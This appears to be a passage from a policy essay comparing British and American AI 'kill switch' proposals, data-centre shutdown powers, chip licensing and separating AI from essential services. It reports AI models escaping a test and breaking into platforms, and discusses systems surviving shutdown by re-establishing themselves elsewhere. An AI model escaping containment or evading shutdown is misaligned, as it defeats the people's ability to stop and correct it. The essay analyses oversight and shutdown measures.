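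It also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism seems fair for most American proposals, but less so for the British ones, which include equipment and drills.

### The British amendments

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to protect essential services from cyber attacks. Labour MP Alex Sobel later proposed adding a power to shut down AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported his proposal, along with Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

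Under the text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a whole data centre or of the AI systems it uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- a network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise
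- an AI system running from a data centre caused it or contributed to it
- the compromise has a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order. They would also have to keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises.

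The exercises could provide evidence that is missing today if operators switched off the AI machines in a shared building while the other tenants kept working. NC12 doesn't require this. Its aim is to check that an operator can receive an order safely and carry it out, and the regulations might allow a rehearsal in which nobody turns anything off.

NC12 has no exemption for essential services. The minister could close a whole building even if stopping one AI system would be enough, because NC12 doesn't specify which to try first. It defines the AI systems it covers partly as those available to operators of essential services, so it clearly covers a model that hospitals use.

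If the minister used the amendment's enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning off systems, only the operator or provider would have to receive written notice. A hospital with systems in the building would have no right to be told. The operator or provider could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The amendment requires notice only of action the minister has already taken, although Computer Weekly describes it as giving operators as much notice as possible.

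The rules on restarting could also prolong the harm. After a shutdown, a data centre could not resume operations until its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The text makes no exception for parts of the building unrelated to the AI. A bank with servers in a neighbouring hall might therefore have to wait days, even if restoring their power would take an hour.

There may be a gap in enforcement too. NC12 makes it an offence to break the rules on equipment, communication, exercises and restarting, but does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself. Other parts of the Bill might cover this.

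Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons grouped NC12 with many other proposals for debate on 16 June. NC12 did not become part of the Bill at that stage, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had to propose a new version in the Lords in August.

His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also lets the minister close either a data centre or an AI system. But it places duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators, and breaching them could lead to up to two years in prison. Including providers makes a narrow shutdown more practical, because a provider can usually stop its own model without affecting the building's other tenants. The new version also has no exemption for essential services.

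Clement-Jones added a subsection on penalties, which moved the emergency powers from subsection 6 to subsection 7, but the duty to notify companies still refers to subsection 6, apparently because of a drafting mistake. Read literally, the text might not require anyone to tell a company when the minister used the powers.

Clement-Jones called the proposal a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale (2026), in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, reports that the government had rejected the calls by mid-September.

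One argument against a British switch, quoted in Hale's headline, is that the country would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in the United States. A minister in London can close a data centre in Slough but not one in Virginia. But the power was partly meant for AI on British soil. According to Computer Weekly, Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, wrote on X that the UK was not truly sovereign on AI if it couldn't "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil.

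The Lords considered the Bill in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. The proposal therefore could not have passed at that stage against the government's wishes, although its supporters could bring it back later. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which is about understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

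### Turning off a supplier's product

Other government amendments could have a more selective effect. Those in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let the Secretary of State give orders to certain organisations, including providers of essential services, when another company's product or service created a national security risk. An order could require the organisation to stop using, remove or disable the product.

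This power applies to customers. The minister could order a bank to disconnect a dangerous model from its payment system, and the bank's other software would keep running. The model would also keep running for everyone who had not received an order. The order would therefore protect the bank but do little about an AI that was attacking other organisations.

These amendments are also more careful about essential services than NC12. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, and the order could include measures to reduce the effects on essential services. The minister would normally consult the customer and the supplier first, and the order would have to allow a reasonable time for any action it required. Those protections suit the gradual removal of a risky supplier. They might take too long in an emergency, although the minister could skip the consultation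 if it would harm national security.

The Bill's existing powers might let a minister order a data centre operator to isolate its AI halls, though nobody has tested this. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes a power to instruct regulated organisations, which would include data centres, to take proportionate steps in response to credible cyber threats to national security, such as separating high-risk networks.

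### When the law also protects the building

The law could both protect a data centre and let a minister order it closed. The Bill would bring medium and large data centres under the rules for essential services, so their operators would have to meet security standards, keep contingency plans and report significant incidents. NC12 would also require operators to be ready to shut those data centres down.

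The two duties conflict most directly when the operator obeys a shutdown order. Closing the building interrupts every tenant, which might count as an incident the operator must report. The Bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Tenants could also breach their own duties, because a bank, for example, would still have to keep payments running. NC12 does not say that obeying an order excuses anyone from these other duties.

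Large-scale disruption to essential services is also one of the dangers that would justify a shutdown under NC12. If closing a shared building took hospitals and payments offline, the order would cause some of the harm it was supposed to prevent. The order might still be right if the AI threatened far more people, but the minister could not judge that without knowing what was in the building.

The government may not know this even about its own departments. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told MPs in the June debate that she had spent seven years asking how much departments depend on AWS and Microsoft, and that the government doesn't track it.

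The protected status is a poor guide to which buildings a shutdown should spare. Kanishka Narayan, the minister taking the Bill through the Commons, said in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) that the government uses a data centre's capacity as a proxy measure of how essential it is. A huge AI campus with no hospital or bank in it would qualify, while a small building with a region's patient records might not. Narayan said the rules for critical suppliers would partly cover small but important sites.

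Baroness Kidron proposed a more direct remedy in the list of amendments that the UK Parliament published on 21 August. A data centre of any size would qualify if the regulator, Ofcom, thought an incident there would be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life. That would add the small building with the patient records but still leave the AI campus covered.

The Bill would at least give regulators a list of sites. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), operators would have to submit details such as their names and addresses. If operators also had to say which halls held accelerators and which held essential services, a minister could choose whether to close a whole building or only part of it.

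*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes responses that range from isolating particular systems to shutting down critical infrastructure and accepting the collateral damage. It distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. When regaining control is still possible, an official has to compare the harm from a shutdown with the harm from waiting, which is much easier if someone has already worked out what each building supports.

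### The American bills

The main American proposals are about models rather than buildings. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of powerful AI to be able to restrict access to their models, slow them down, suspend them or shut them down completely, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or disable a system. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

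An exemption for essential services would matter less here than in Britain. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that blocking a model can leave the databases in the same cloud running. The people at risk would be those whose own software calls the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on AI.

The milder measures might help some of these users. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes a gradual response in which the developer first slows a dangerous system or limits its access, and shuts it down only in more serious cases. A developer could block the public and leave hospitals connected if it knew which accounts belonged to hospitals.

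Slowing a model down would be less useful for services that need a quick answer. Suppose a bank allows its fraud model half a second to check each payment. If the slowed model takes five seconds, every check fails, and the bank is no better off than if the model were shut down.

The Act might have no effect in the white paper's scenario, where the original developer has no control over the adapted model. That would depend on whether the firm that adapted the model also counted as a developer under the law.

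Ted Lieu's office calls the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "warning shots". Critics doubt that a federal switch would have stopped them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would meet only the legal minimum, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

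The first objection seems stronger to me than the second if the order has to go through several government departments, but less so if the developer has already rehearsed its part.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require an off switch but would leave control of it mainly to developers, according to Világgazdaság. A developer knows which of its jobs are running and can stop them faster than a government department could. But it also loses money and falls behind its rivals whenever it does so.

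None of these bills had become law by the autumn. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the Kill Switch Act as stalled in September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an Emergency Button bill, and that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced one in the House eight days later.

California has not yet chosen a method. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered that an expert panel be set up to draft a guide to AI safety, and the panel must consider an off switch as one option. About two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a state bill that would have required such switches. The panel could usefully examine which services would stop along with a model, which the federal bills leave largely to the developers.

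| Proposal | What it would switch off | Who would decide | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 (UK) | A data centre, or AI systems it uses or deploys | Secretary of State | Not added in the Commons |
| Lords version (UK) | A data centre, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale | Secretary of State | Rejected by the government |
| Orders about suppliers (UK) | A supplier's product inside a customer's systems | Secretary of State | Proposed by the government |
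| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A developer's model, fully or partly | Developer or Secretary of Homeland Security | Stalled |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | A developer's model | Mainly the developer | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
| California's panel | Undecided | Undecided | Ordered in September |

### Laws on disconnecting large power users

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when a grid power shortage forces it to disconnect customers. These users include most large AI campuses.

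The equipment could help in an AI emergency, but the law does not clearly allow officials to use it for one. It is meant for power shortages, and a dangerous model can run when Texas has plenty of electricity. In some emergencies, the grid operator can also ask a large user to switch to its own generators, which helps the grid but leaves the accelerators running.

The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. It is not clear that a data centre could claim an exemption because it stores a hospital's records. The 75-megawatt threshold gives some protection, since many ordinary cloud buildings are smaller, but it would also exclude a small installation running a single dangerous model.

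Grid regulators worry instead that large computing sites already disconnect too easily. In May 2026 NERC issued a rare top-level alert about such disconnections, according to Carbon Direct's *Inside NERC's Level 3 Alert on data center loads*. A utility would want to cut off a large campus in steps, so a law on AI shutdowns would need to specify how long the utility could take.

### Keeping AI on separate sites

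Engineers could make these legal choices easier by separating AI from other computing in advance. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, advise keeping AI chips and important non-AI computing on separate sites. An authority could then close an AI site without first checking whether it also ran a hospital's systems.

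Google's AI zones, which are physically separate from its standard zones, show that a hyperscaler can do this for part of its business. Moving existing accelerators would be expensive. Take the invented company with 600 megawatts of AI spread over 30 shared regions. If new buildings cost $10 million a megawatt, a round figure that leaves out the chips, it would have to spend

600 × $10 million = $6 billion.

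Applying the rule only to new sites would cost much less, because the densest AI racks need new buildings anyway, but existing shared sites would remain a problem as long as their accelerators stayed in use.

Distance need not cause a serious delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so putting the accelerators 50 kilometres from a bank's database adds about half a millisecond to each round trip, which a fraud check could easily tolerate. But the bank would then depend on two sites and the cable between them, and a fire at the AI site could stop fraud checks for every bank in the region.

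Putting AI in separate buildings also doesn't separate the software it shares with ordinary services. If both sites use the same identity system, a mistake while blocking the AI could lock a hospital out of its records. AWS runs a separate identity system for its US government regions, which suggests that a provider could also run AI under separate management software. The provider would need more staff and duplicate tools, and customers would find it harder to use AI with data they keep in the ordinary cloud.

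### Unplugging chips and licensing them

Where AI and other computing already share a building, MIRI's researchers suggest that operators could unplug chosen chips while inspectors watch. This is slow but very selective, and inspectors can see that an unplugged machine is off. It also doesn't depend on the cloud's control plane.

The time needed to unplug AI racks depends on the size of the site. Suppose ten technicians each need five minutes per rack. They could disconnect the roughly 140 AI racks in one of the company's shared regions in 70 minutes. The company's 900-megawatt dedicated campus would have about 6,400 racks, and the same team would need more than two days to disconnect them. The operator could instead cut power to whole buildings there first and have the inspectors check the racks afterwards. Unplugging individual racks is therefore most practical at shared sites, where a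 selective cut matters most, as long as someone knows which racks to unplug.

Chips could also be designed to stop working without a valid licence. Researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, proposed this in February 2024, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. Each accelerator would carry a small extra processor holding a digital certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the regulator revoked the licence, the accelerator would stop. Ordinary servers would not have this processor, so a hospital's database would keep running beside a stopped accelerator.

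Shorter licences make a shutdown faster but leave less time to repair a fault in the licensing system. If licences last a week and the regulator can only refuse to renew them, a chip will keep working for an average of three and a half days after the decision. If they last an hour, the average falls to 30 minutes, but a fault lasting more than an hour would stop every licensed chip, including those checking payments. For comparison, the AWS failure of October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours.

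HotHardware also points out that hackers would have a strong reason to attack such a system, because it could turn off other people's chips. The regulator would also need to know which chips were running the dangerous model at that moment, since a cloud provider can move a job to different machines. Licences would not affect the millions of accelerators already sold without the extra processor.

Controls on individual AI agents could be narrower still. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, told IT Brew that a business using a service such as AWS Bedrock could give each agent its own identity and limit what that identity can reach. If one agent misbehaved, the business could cancel its access and leave the others working. A hospital could stop a faulty scheduling agent this way, but only if it knew about the agent and the agent had not obtained other credentials.

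### If the system can run elsewhere

One objection to all these measures is that a system able to start running elsewhere before the order takes effect would survive the closure of any one site. Colgan and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves. They think a power cut could still be useful against those.

The most capable models also need scarce hardware, so a system that survived the loss of a site could have fewer copies or run on slower machines. That would give people more time to find the remaining copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. Closing a site would then be one of several measures, and operators could block the system's accounts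 and network connections first.

The program that directs an AI agent can be harder to stop than the model it uses. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this program can be only 20 to 30 lines long and can switch to another company's model when its first one goes offline. A hospital's note-taking software could keep working after a shutdown by switching models in the same way. If a government blocked every possible substitute model to stop the agent, the hospital would lose those substitutes too.

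Gruetzemacher recommends investing in systems that give an AI less to attack, in case nobody can regain control of it. A hospital that can keep treating patients while disconnected from the internet would be better protected from both a rogue AI and the shutdown meant to stop it.
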